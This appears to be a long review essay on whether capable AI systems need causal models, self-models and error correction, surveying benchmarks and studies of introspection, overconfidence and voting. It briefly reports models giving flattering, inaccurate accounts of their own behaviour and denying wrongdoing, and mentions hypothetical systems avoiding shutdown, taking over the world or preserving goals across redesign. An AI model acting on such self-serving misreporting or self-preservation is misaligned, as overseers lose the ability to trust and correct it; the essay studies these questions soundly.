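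A common test of causal reasoning is CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions. Each question describes which variables affect which, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would raise the chance of recovery. Some versions use nonsense words or causal links that defy common sense. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 94% to 95% right on every version when it could reason before answering, so it was not relying on remembered facts about smoking or medicine.

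A model that scores well on CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning, may be relying on something other than causal reasoning. If old people are more likely both to take a drug and to die, comparing takers with non-takers makes the drug look worse than it is. To correct for this, a reasoner needs to know which variables affect which. Yet when Clarke and colleagues deleted that information from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. In many CLadder questions, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer. A simple classifier that used only surface features, such as the order of the numbers and the presence of certain phrases, reached 87% accuracy.

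Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned these patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. That is possible, but the deletions are better evidence about the test than about the models, because someone who understood causation perfectly might also compare the two probabilities if nobody mentioned a complication. GPT-5.5 scored only 81% when it had to answer without reasoning first, so working through the questions clearly helped, but high scores on CLadder cannot show whether it was calculating causal effects or finding shortcuts.

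Low scores can be just as hard to interpret. Clarke and colleagues found that every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 scored between 48% and 53% on a second test, CounterBench, which is no better than guessing. They take this as a failure to generalize. But the models had to reply with one word, which may partly explain the scores, since it would be odd if years of progress had made no difference.

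*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced the variable names in CLadder questions with symbols such as X1. On questions about interventions, the accuracy of nine large open-weight models fell by an average of 6.7 points. However, the models had to answer immediately, and the replacement introduced errors into some questions. For example, one original question asks whether taking all assigned drugs increases the chance of freckles, but the renamed version asks about the chance of X2, which stands for "treatment", instead of X3, which stands for freckles. Unfamiliar names can also hurt reasoning that isn't about causes. When *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the entities in documents with fictitious ones, six of nine models did significantly worse on arithmetic questions.

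### Learning to experiment from records

Most of a language model's training is predicting recorded text. Records of what occurs together are rarely enough to determine what causes what, but a system trained only on recorded data can still become good at finding causes, because it may learn from the data how to experiment.

In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues showed that agents can learn to experiment by imitation. They trained agents to imitate records of an expert who first changed variables to see their effects and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents took no actions during training, but when they could act, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the records. Changing something and watching what happens works whichever variable is the cause, so an agent can learn this procedure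 without knowing the answer in advance. The researchers also found that a language model could apply such a strategy after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

This does not contradict Richens and Everitt, whose agents must decide well as soon as conditions change, because Lampinen's agents could gather the missing information first. They needed both records that included experiments and a chance to run their own.

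Later tests have made the experiments much harder. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion, such as gravity that fades unusually fast with distance. The models chose where to place particles, observed how they moved, and submitted both an explanation and a program to predict new trajectories. The best model passed about half the worlds. The models consistently failed when something was hidden, such as an invisible type of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, much as Kepler's laws predicted the planets' orbits without the explanation Newton later gave.

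Wiemann and colleagues told the models to look for a law and warned them that it might be unfamiliar. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 12 models only to explore simulated rooms with balls and boxes, and let them build tools. The researchers had changed one physical law in 14 of the 15 rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra discovered the changed law in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did.

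Some of GPT-6-Astra's experiments were very good. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball exchanged colours when they collided. This could mean that collisions swapped the balls' colours, or that they turned every red ball blue and every blue ball red. GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls, which would stay red under the first rule and turn blue under the second. They stayed red, which ruled out the second. In another room, GPT-6-Astra dropped its planned test to investigate a ball that had started moving unexpectedly. Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash saw a similar movement in that room but carried on with its plan.

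A discovery counted only if it included the conditions under which the law applied and had experimental support. An explorer that showed two red balls attract each other could still fail if it did not find out how the attraction depended on distance. Claude-Opus-5 identified the law in 16.7% of attempts but never supported its whole report with adequate evidence. GPT-6-Astra's rate rose to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues told it to find a law and gave it a clue about the room, so part of the difficulty was noticing that something needed explaining. Allowing GPT-6-Astra 500 turns instead of 100 did not help, because it usually stopped after about 40.

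These tests cannot show how much of this skill comes from recorded text, because developers now also train language models by trial and error on interactive tasks. The tests do show that finding causes takes more than knowing how to run a controlled experiment. An investigator also has to notice what is strange, think of variables that nobody has named, and keep going until the explanation is complete.

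### Mathematics without interventions

Mathematics looks like a counterexample to the claim that capability requires causal knowledge. AI systems now prove major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet nobody can intervene on a mathematical fact, such as 7 being odd, the way an engineer can raise the temperature of a reactor and see what changes.

A defender of the claim can reply that proving a theorem is a kind of acting. Each step changes what remains to be proved, and a good prover has to anticipate which steps will help complete the proof, so it needs a sort of world model that covers the results of its own steps. Mathematicians also ask what happens if they drop an assumption, which resembles an intervention, but they find the answer by logical deduction, without any knowledge of causes. If that deduction counts as causal knowledge, the claim means little more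 than that capability requires reasoning.

The language models that prove theorems have also read a great deal about physics, medicine and people, so their success doesn't show that a system ignorant of causes could match them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is a clearer case, because nothing in its training concerned the physical world. Trinh and colleagues trained its neural network from scratch on computer-generated geometry problems (*Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*, 2024). Combined with a program that makes logical deductions, the network solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

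A theorem prover can do without causal knowledge because the rules of logic are fixed, whereas a tester changes the conditions that Richens and Everitt's agents face. A computer can also check a finished proof, so a bad guess wastes only time. Few other activities offer either advantage. A system that had to run a laboratory, win a war or avoid being switched off would need to know how its actions affect equipment and people, however good it was at proofs.

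### Where a poor causal model is enough

Systems have succeeded without a good causal model when conditions stayed the same as in training, such as in predicting orbits, making legal Othello moves, balancing a familiar pole, and geometry, where the rules are fixed. No system with a badly wrong model in these experiments succeeded at long plans or adapted reliably to changed causes.

The second finding is weaker than the first because few studies have tested it. Yang and colleagues scored models on whether they discovered causes, so a model that missed the altered law failed automatically. The pendulum and CartPole agents come closer to a direct test, since their planning failed when their predictions were poor, but their tasks are very simple. A better experiment would compare systems that are equally good at familiar tasks but differ in causal knowledge, changing their surroundings without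 warning to see which can still reach a wide range of goals.

GPT-6-Astra's results also suggest that a system can be broadly capable even if it often misses unfamiliar causes. It may know everyday causes well from its training, and that knowledge is enough for most work. So the claim that competence requires causal understanding is most plausible for a system that pursues long plans in conditions its training did not cover, such as a machine that took over the world to make paperclips.

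## Whether a capable system needs an accurate model of itself

A machine that carries out long plans in the physical world is part of the world it plans about. Its body can break, its actions change what it later observes, and whether a plan works depends on its own future choices. Morari's second thesis, which is based on this fact, is that a sufficiently accurate model of a complex world includes the system that has the model. But "self-model" covers several kinds of information, and a system can have some of them without the others.

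### Five kinds of self-model

| Kind of self-knowledge | Example | A task that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the world | Where its arm is, which changes it caused, what could destroy it | Working safely around unfamiliar machinery |
| Abilities | It can fix most software bugs but few that involve timing | Turning down work when failure is costly |
| Tendencies | It often gives in when a user insists | Planning around its own likely mistakes |
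| Internal states | It is unsure, or is holding a particular word in mind | Telling its own earlier words from words someone inserted |
| Goals | It wants paperclips for their own sake | Designing a different machine to pursue the same goals |

A thermostat works without any of this information. If someone mounts it above a radiator, it will register the room as warmer than it is and switch the heating off too early, and it has no way to detect the mistake. The person who installs it has to know how its location affects its readings.

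A chess engine needs slightly more. It has to keep track of which pieces are its own and how much time it has left. It also needs an assumption about its future behaviour, because the value of a move depends on what it will play afterwards. Engines usually assume that they will keep choosing the best move they can find. They don't need to represent that they are programs or that someone could unplug the computer. This limited self-model is enough to beat every human player, because no move in chess can damage the engine.

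### Agents that are part of their world

A robot with only a chess engine's self-model would be in danger. Suppose it tracks its arm's position accurately but has no information that the arm can break. When a part falls into a running press, the robot calculates that reaching in is the quickest way to get it back. It loses the arm, even though its model of the press may have been perfect. Trial and error could teach it about minor damage, since some movements would stop working, but it can't learn from an accident that destroys it.

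*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of rational agents, traces difficulties of this kind to the assumption, standard in most theories, that an agent is separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game. The survey calls this player Alexei. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Another character, Emmy, lives in the real world. She is made of the same material as her surroundings, is much smaller than they are, and can change or come to harm.

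The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, resembles Alexei. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could simulate AIXI itself, so none of those environments includes it.

An engineer can protect the robot without giving it this understanding by programming it to keep its arm out of presses, but that rule covers only the dangers the engineer foresaw. To cope with unfamiliar machines, the robot needs the general information that its body obeys the same physics as everything else.

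*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues that because a system is part of its surroundings, a sufficiently general model of them must also represent the system's state, memory, uncertainty, actions and possible future updates. The argument depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently general". A computer that forecasts the weather is part of the world it models and warms the air around its building, but leaving itself out does not make its forecasts noticeably worse. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she has to leave out most of its detail, including much of the detail about herself, but she needs the facts about herself that affect her plans.

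Some self-knowledge can make decisions harder. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns a probability of zero to taking the $10. It then can't work out what would follow from taking the $10 in the usual way, because that would require dividing by zero.

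An agent that knows its own program and reasons by proof can also go wrong. Suppose it must choose between $5 and $10, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. It would then take the $5 if it proved the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

1. If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5.
2. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent would not be taking the $10.
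3. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can establish this by studying its own program.
4. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement itself. With enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

A little uncertainty about its own choice does not always help an agent. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will then expect turning right to go badly, because its circuits would be damaged. A partial remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it sees what really follows. This is a problem more for theory than for engineers, because no practical system reasons by proof about its entire program. But it does count against the idea that a more complete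 self-model always makes an agent more competent, because an agent can compare its options only if it treats its own choice as open.

### From predicting actions to modelling oneself

In an essay on AI consciousness, Nayebi argues that an agent with a good world model has a good self-model "just by construction", because the agent must predict the effects of its own actions. Nayebi exempts thermostats and computer-controlled characters in arcade games, which do not need to represent long-term goals.

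The inference holds for one kind of self-knowledge. The world models in Nayebi's theorems predict what is likely to happen if the agent takes an action. An agent can know what happens when it pulls a lever without knowing whether it will pull it. In the tests for agents with hidden states, the agent places its bet and the environment then runs through a prescribed series of actions, so the agent's own inclinations make no difference. Nayebi accepts the general point, writing that "necessity is task-relative".

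Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, found a similar separation in a very small neural network. The network predicted four fluctuating signals and learned to account for its own actions, which pushed one of the signals up or down. Ye then trained it to mark internally whether it was acting, had just stopped or had been inactive for some time. A simple classifier reading the network's internal activity recognized only 12.3% of the moments just after the network had stopped acting.

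In a related experiment, Ye trained the network to mark when it was acting, then stopped that training. The classifier could still read the marker with 94.9% accuracy when the actions came from the network's own internal state. When Ye replaced the actions with random ones that had similar statistics, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 53.9%, close to guessing. Ye concludes that the network keeps information about itself only while that information helps with prediction. A result from one tiny network can't establish a general law, but it fits Nayebi's theorems, which likewise require only the information that the task uses.

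*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) gives a different argument that a capable system needs a model of itself, based on the difference between observing an event and causing it. Suppose Bob has always seen Alice wear a raincoat when it rains, and never at other times. Bob wants rain, so he forces Alice into her raincoat. This fails because he treats Alice putting on a raincoat for her usual reasons and Alice wearing one because he made her as the same event. To avoid this mistake, he needs something in his model that marks the changes he caused. Bennett and colleagues call this a first-order self, and note that researchers have observed it in insects as well as mammals.

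They set two conditions for a system to develop such a marker. It must be able to represent the difference between its own interventions and other events, and its survival must depend on doing so. *No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) adds formal proofs of necessity and computer simulations for three levels of self. The second level concerns how others see the system. The third binds the system's future self, which makes it rational to trust the system over long periods.

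Nayebi points out that Bennett's framework relies on additional assumptions about representation and incentives. The incentive assumption makes the conclusion less surprising, since under it success already depends on the self-model. The argument is still convincing for the first level, because almost any system that learns by acting has to separate the effects of its own actions from everything else. But if an insect has this kind of self, a system can have one and know nothing about its own abilities or goals.

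### Knowledge of one's own tendencies

An agent sometimes needs to know what it is likely to do later. Suppose a delivery robot can use a main road, which takes 15 minutes, or a shortcut with an awkward turn. The shortcut takes 10 minutes if the robot makes the turn and 40 if it misses it. A robot that assumes it will always make the turn takes the shortcut. If it misses the turn 30% of the time, the shortcut takes an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 minutes, so it should have taken the main road.

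A robot that never missed the turn would lose nothing by ignoring its own tendencies. The robot that sometimes misses it could also ignore them on a familiar route. After enough trips, it would have a record showing that the shortcut takes 19 minutes on average, and it could use that figure without knowing whether traffic or its own mistakes caused the delays. Knowledge of its tendencies is most useful to a fallible agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it has no such record.

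Researchers can check how much of this knowledge a broadly capable language model has by asking it what it would do and then observing what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine evaluations of behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each leading model with and without reasoning, making twelve entries.

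One evaluation measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Blandfort and Pawar asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the actual rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives averages across the evaluations and models.

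| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown its own results in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | +0.35 |
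| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the models did not do measurably worse when the question was no longer about them. Their answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's past results to a separate model, the separate model predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did. They conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, presumably learned from text, but little knowledge of themselves in particular.

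Low scores would be weak evidence of poor self-knowledge if all models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing specific to itself to know. Models were nearly alike in academic ability, where only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model. In evaluations of whether agents followed a policy, the share was as high as 97%. But those evaluations involve long interactions, and the models saw only the opening situation, so their poor predictions there may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting a conversation.

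Leading models were not detectably better than smaller models at describing themselves. On four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their correlation was 0.02 higher, with a margin of error from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a small improvement remains possible.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. An engineer who wants to forecast an untested model's behaviour would do better to ask about AI agents in general or to measure a similar model.

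These models do a great deal of skilled work, so that work evidently does not require them to describe their own tendencies accurately. They may still use information about themselves that they cannot report, as Ye's network used information about its actions that a classifier could not read. But for self-knowledge to lead a system to revise its goals, the system must presumably be able to reason about that knowledge, and Blandfort and Pawar found little self-knowledge of that kind.

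### Overconfidence about abilities

Poor knowledge of one's abilities is more obviously harmful. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A model earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and could decline any contract. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that knew exactly what it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

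Every model overestimated its chances. Their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so their poor results came from the overestimates. If a model puts its chance of success at 80% when the true chance is 50%, it calculates an expected gain of 60 cents on a contract whose true expected gain is zero. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures and accepted fewer contracts, and their profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and continued to make almost no profit.

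Most of the models did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. This may reflect self-knowledge, or the models may just be recognizing which tasks are hard for everyone. The second explanation is plausible because Blandfort and Pawar found that models mostly succeed and fail in the same academic subjects. In a separate test on 1,140 programming tasks, only the Claude family showed a trend of more capable models predicting success better. The Llama and GPT families did not.

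A model can remain overconfident even when it examines finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
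| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models seem to have had trouble recognizing bad repairs in general, which is a failure to judge code as much as a lack of self-knowledge. Favouritism towards their own work does not explain these gaps. GPT rated repairs by its own model higher than those by another company's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher than its own, and both were overconfident whichever model wrote the repairs.

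Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. For GPT, this lowered confidence in good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so it made the model more cautious but no better at telling them apart. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on bad repairs, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Asking for estimates partway through the work did not solve the problem. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17% as the work went on, but it dropped almost as much for failed repairs as for successful ones.

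In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) examined whether models make better decisions when they are told their weaknesses. Wang measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight fields, then gave them tasks that combined two fields. The models could answer on their own, use a tool or ask for help. Wang counted how often a model answered incorrectly on its own in one of its weak fields.

| Condition | Share of weak-field parts that ended in confident failure |
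|---|---|
| No information about its own accuracy | 60.0% |
| Told its own scores | 60.5% |
| Told its scores and instructed to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program used the scores to decide when to pass work on | 14.3% |

Telling the models their scores made no significant difference, but having the outside program decide for them made a large one. The last figure overstates the program's benefit, however, because Wang assumed that whoever received the difficult work would solve it. With a helper that was right only half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%. The program also handed off much work that the model would have done correctly.

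The outside program needed accurate information about what each model could do, but the model did not have to use that information itself, just as a person, not the thermostat, chooses where to mount it. A system can also manage without predicting its own success well if failures do little harm and are easy to detect, as when a computer checks a proof. A machine has neither advantage if it acts alone and one failed attempt could end its plans. Barkan and colleagues note that overconfidence therefore limits some current risks from misaligned AI, since a system that misjudges its chances is more likely to fail when it attempts something drastic. But they warn that future models could quickly become better at judging their chances.

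### Introspection

Other experiments have found that models do have some access to their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model. Lindsey then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey added it at the best point in the network and the right strength. In those cases, they reported the injected thought before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

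Models learn from human writing how people talk about their thoughts, and can imitate this talk without examining their own internal states. Lindsey therefore counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and does not come from the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

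Another experiment tested whether a model could use introspection to recognize words it hadn't meant to write. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. The model had apparently checked the word against its record of what it had been about to write. This ability would help a system that anyone can interfere with. But Lindsey stresses that models usually fail at introspection, and the same models do capable work without noticing most planted concepts.

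In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own output without first writing out any reasoning. One task was to name a particular word among the first ten of a reply the model had not yet written, and another was to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after thinking at length. On average, models predicted their own output better than other models predicted it, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time.

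This can be reconciled with Blandfort and Pawar, who found almost no advantage, because the two studies tested models on different information. A model that predicts the third word of its reply can draw on the same computation that is about to produce the reply. But the computation for any single answer does not contain the rate at which the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Similarly, a person can usually report what she is about to say but may have no idea how often she interrupts people.

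Blandfort and Pawar suggest this explanation, and their training experiments support it. Models trained to predict their responses to single prompts got better at that but not at describing their general tendencies. Training models on their overall record also changed their behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before training.

Naphade and colleagues found that a model can learn to predict parts of its own answers without being trained to do so. They trained a small model to begin its answers to certain questions with particular words, and it became better at predicting those words when asked. Ordinary training may therefore give a model some knowledge of its individual responses as a side effect.

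The subject of the questions may also explain part of the difference. Most of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations concerned behaviour that reflects badly on a model, and in some of them models denied ever doing anything wrong. Naphade and colleagues asked mostly about harmless output, where no answer would flatter the model.

### Pursuing goals without being able to state them

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) shows that a system can choose well without knowing what its choices are based on. This suggests that a system can pursue goals without representing them explicitly, and so may not be able to examine what it wants. In the 2026 study, a language model was trained to choose products for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences. One character might care a great deal about how noisy a washing machine was and very little about its price.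 The training data included only the right choices, not the preferences behind them.

At an early stage, the model's choices matched the hidden preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82. But when the researchers asked it how much each feature mattered, its answers correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. After more training on choices alone, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, so the model chose well long before it reported accurately. Smaller models also learned to choose well but never to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the preferences backwards.

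Atkinson and colleagues think the difference depends on where a network stores the preferences. A network processes information in a series of layers, and the model that reported accurately appeared to store the preferences in earlier layers. When they trained only the early layers of a smaller model, its reports improved markedly. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it becomes available early enough. These were preferences on behalf of fictional characters, and a model's own final goals, if it has any, might work differently. The experiment is still a clear case of a system acting on preferences that it describes wrongly.

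Some tasks do require knowledge of one's goals. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to carry on its work. If the successor is an exact copy, the first agent can pass on its goals without knowing what they are. If the successor has a new design, the first agent has to specify its goals or give the successor a way to learn them, and an error could leave a more powerful machine pursuing something else. A paperclip maximizer planning to improve itself by redesign would therefore have good reason to find out exactly what its goals were, so that it could make sure its successor shared them.

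## Why long tasks need error detection and correction

A machine that redesigned itself, or carried out any other long project, would have to get thousands of steps right. Even a very reliable system will probably make mistakes along the way, so something has to catch them.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability 0.999, its errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. Without error correction, its chance of completing a 1,000-step task is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, an average of one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and its chance of completing the task rises to about 90%.

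Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the length of task a system can complete. A system with accuracy *p* per step can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Systems with 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one can complete tasks ten times as long.

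Long tasks in which any uncorrected error causes failure require either error correction or extraordinary accuracy. To have a 90% chance of completing a million steps without correction, a system could make only about one error per ten million steps on average. Correction is usually easier to achieve than that level of accuracy. But the arithmetic does not prove that every capable system corrects errors, because a system could in principle be that accurate, and some tasks tolerate errors. For example, a typing mistake rarely ruins a report.

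Voting among copies of a system reduces errors even when no copy can detect its own. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If three independent copies vote on each step, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. This raises accuracy per step to about 99.97% and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps to about 74%.

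In a 1956 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. His design carried several copies of each signal and used majority votes to restore them at every stage. He showed that, even though the parts that took the votes could also fail, enough copies could make the machine as reliable as anyone liked, provided that the parts failed independently and rarely enough.

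Voting removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose one in ten of the 99% system's errors affects every copy, perhaps because all the copies misread the same ambiguous instruction. Three votes then give only a 29% chance of completing 1,000 steps, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 37%. Voting lowers accuracy when copies are more likely to make a particular mistake than to be right. If each copy is right 40% of the time and all the wrong copies give the same answer, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

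### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Correction is internal when a system finds and repairs a mistake using only its own information. It is external when the information comes from a test, a tool, another copy of the system or a person. The boundary depends on what counts as the system. For example, a vote among three copies is external to each copy but internal to the group. The distinction matters for arguments about goals because only internal correction requires a system to examine its own work.

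Without either kind of correction, a language model can do worse than the simple arithmetic predicts, because its mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly every model was almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

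Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To test whether earlier mistakes contributed to this, or only the length of the record, the researchers changed how many answers in the record of earlier turns were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as they added more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, were nearly perfect after a long record of correct answers, but mistakes in the record still made them worse. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the most probable way, and a record full of errors makes another error more probable.

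Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that did not reason first, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. So a system can sometimes limit the damage from its mistakes without detecting them, by ignoring its earlier answers.

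Reasoning also let models perform many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could add up 432. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 left about one uncorrected for every 10,000 steps.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined fresh starts with voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg in between. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models that had to write out the whole solution in one go usually failed with more than five or six disks.

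The researchers divided the work into single moves and gave each to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability *p* and every wrong answer is the same, a winning margin of *k* votes selects the right one with probability

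*p<sup>k</sup>* / (*p<sup>k</sup>* + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, roughly the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's shorter answers, the formula gives these chances of solving the whole puzzle:

| Winning margin | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | Almost zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The system made every move correctly. The necessary margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly larger margins. With a margin of eight, even a model that was wrong one time in ten would have about a 98% chance of solving this puzzle.

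The formula assumes independent errors, so Meyerson and colleagues tried to make errors nearly independent by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or unusually long. Such answers often came from confused reasoning. Beyond about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), roughly one answer in ten was wrong. Few answers were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

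Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting helped only slightly, probably because their models performed many steps before each vote. When every attempt contains an error, there may be no correct answer to vote for. Voting after every step removes an error before later steps depend on it.

Each call in the Hanoi system handled one move, did not correct its own errors, and had no information about its own reliability. Nothing in the system evaluated whether the puzzle was worth solving. This counts against the idea that a system must be reflective to complete very long tasks. However, people had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a short conventional program can also solve this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say it remains open whether all important problems can be divided this way. A system that had to invent its own plan would have to notice when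 the plan was wrong, and voting on individual steps would not reveal that.

### Models that check their own work

To correct its own reasoning, a system has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li that measured these abilities separately. Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, because the stronger models' errors were more fundamental.

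Noticing an error is often the hardest part of correcting it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed it its own answers and asked whether they were correct. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it almost always gave a new one, but the new answer was right less than half the time. Overall, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, which means it made about 15% fewer errors. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Reducing its errors by 15% would raise that chance to only 43%.

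Gemma had more information about its mistakes than it reported. The researchers could predict which mistakes it would detect much better from its internal activity just after an answer, before anyone had asked it to check, than from its stated confidence. They could also use this activity to predict which corrections would succeed, somewhat better than chance. They compare Gemma to a person who cannot recall a name but recognizes that a suggested one is wrong.

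Models are much better at correcting their own answers when those answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers without outside help. One task, SAT, was to assign true or false to a set of variables so that a logical formula came out true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires filling in the values. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems whose answers are much harder to check.

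| Model | SAT, before and after review | Expert questions, before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 10% → 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 11% → 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 17% → 24% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the questions) | 97% → 100% | 34% → 35% |

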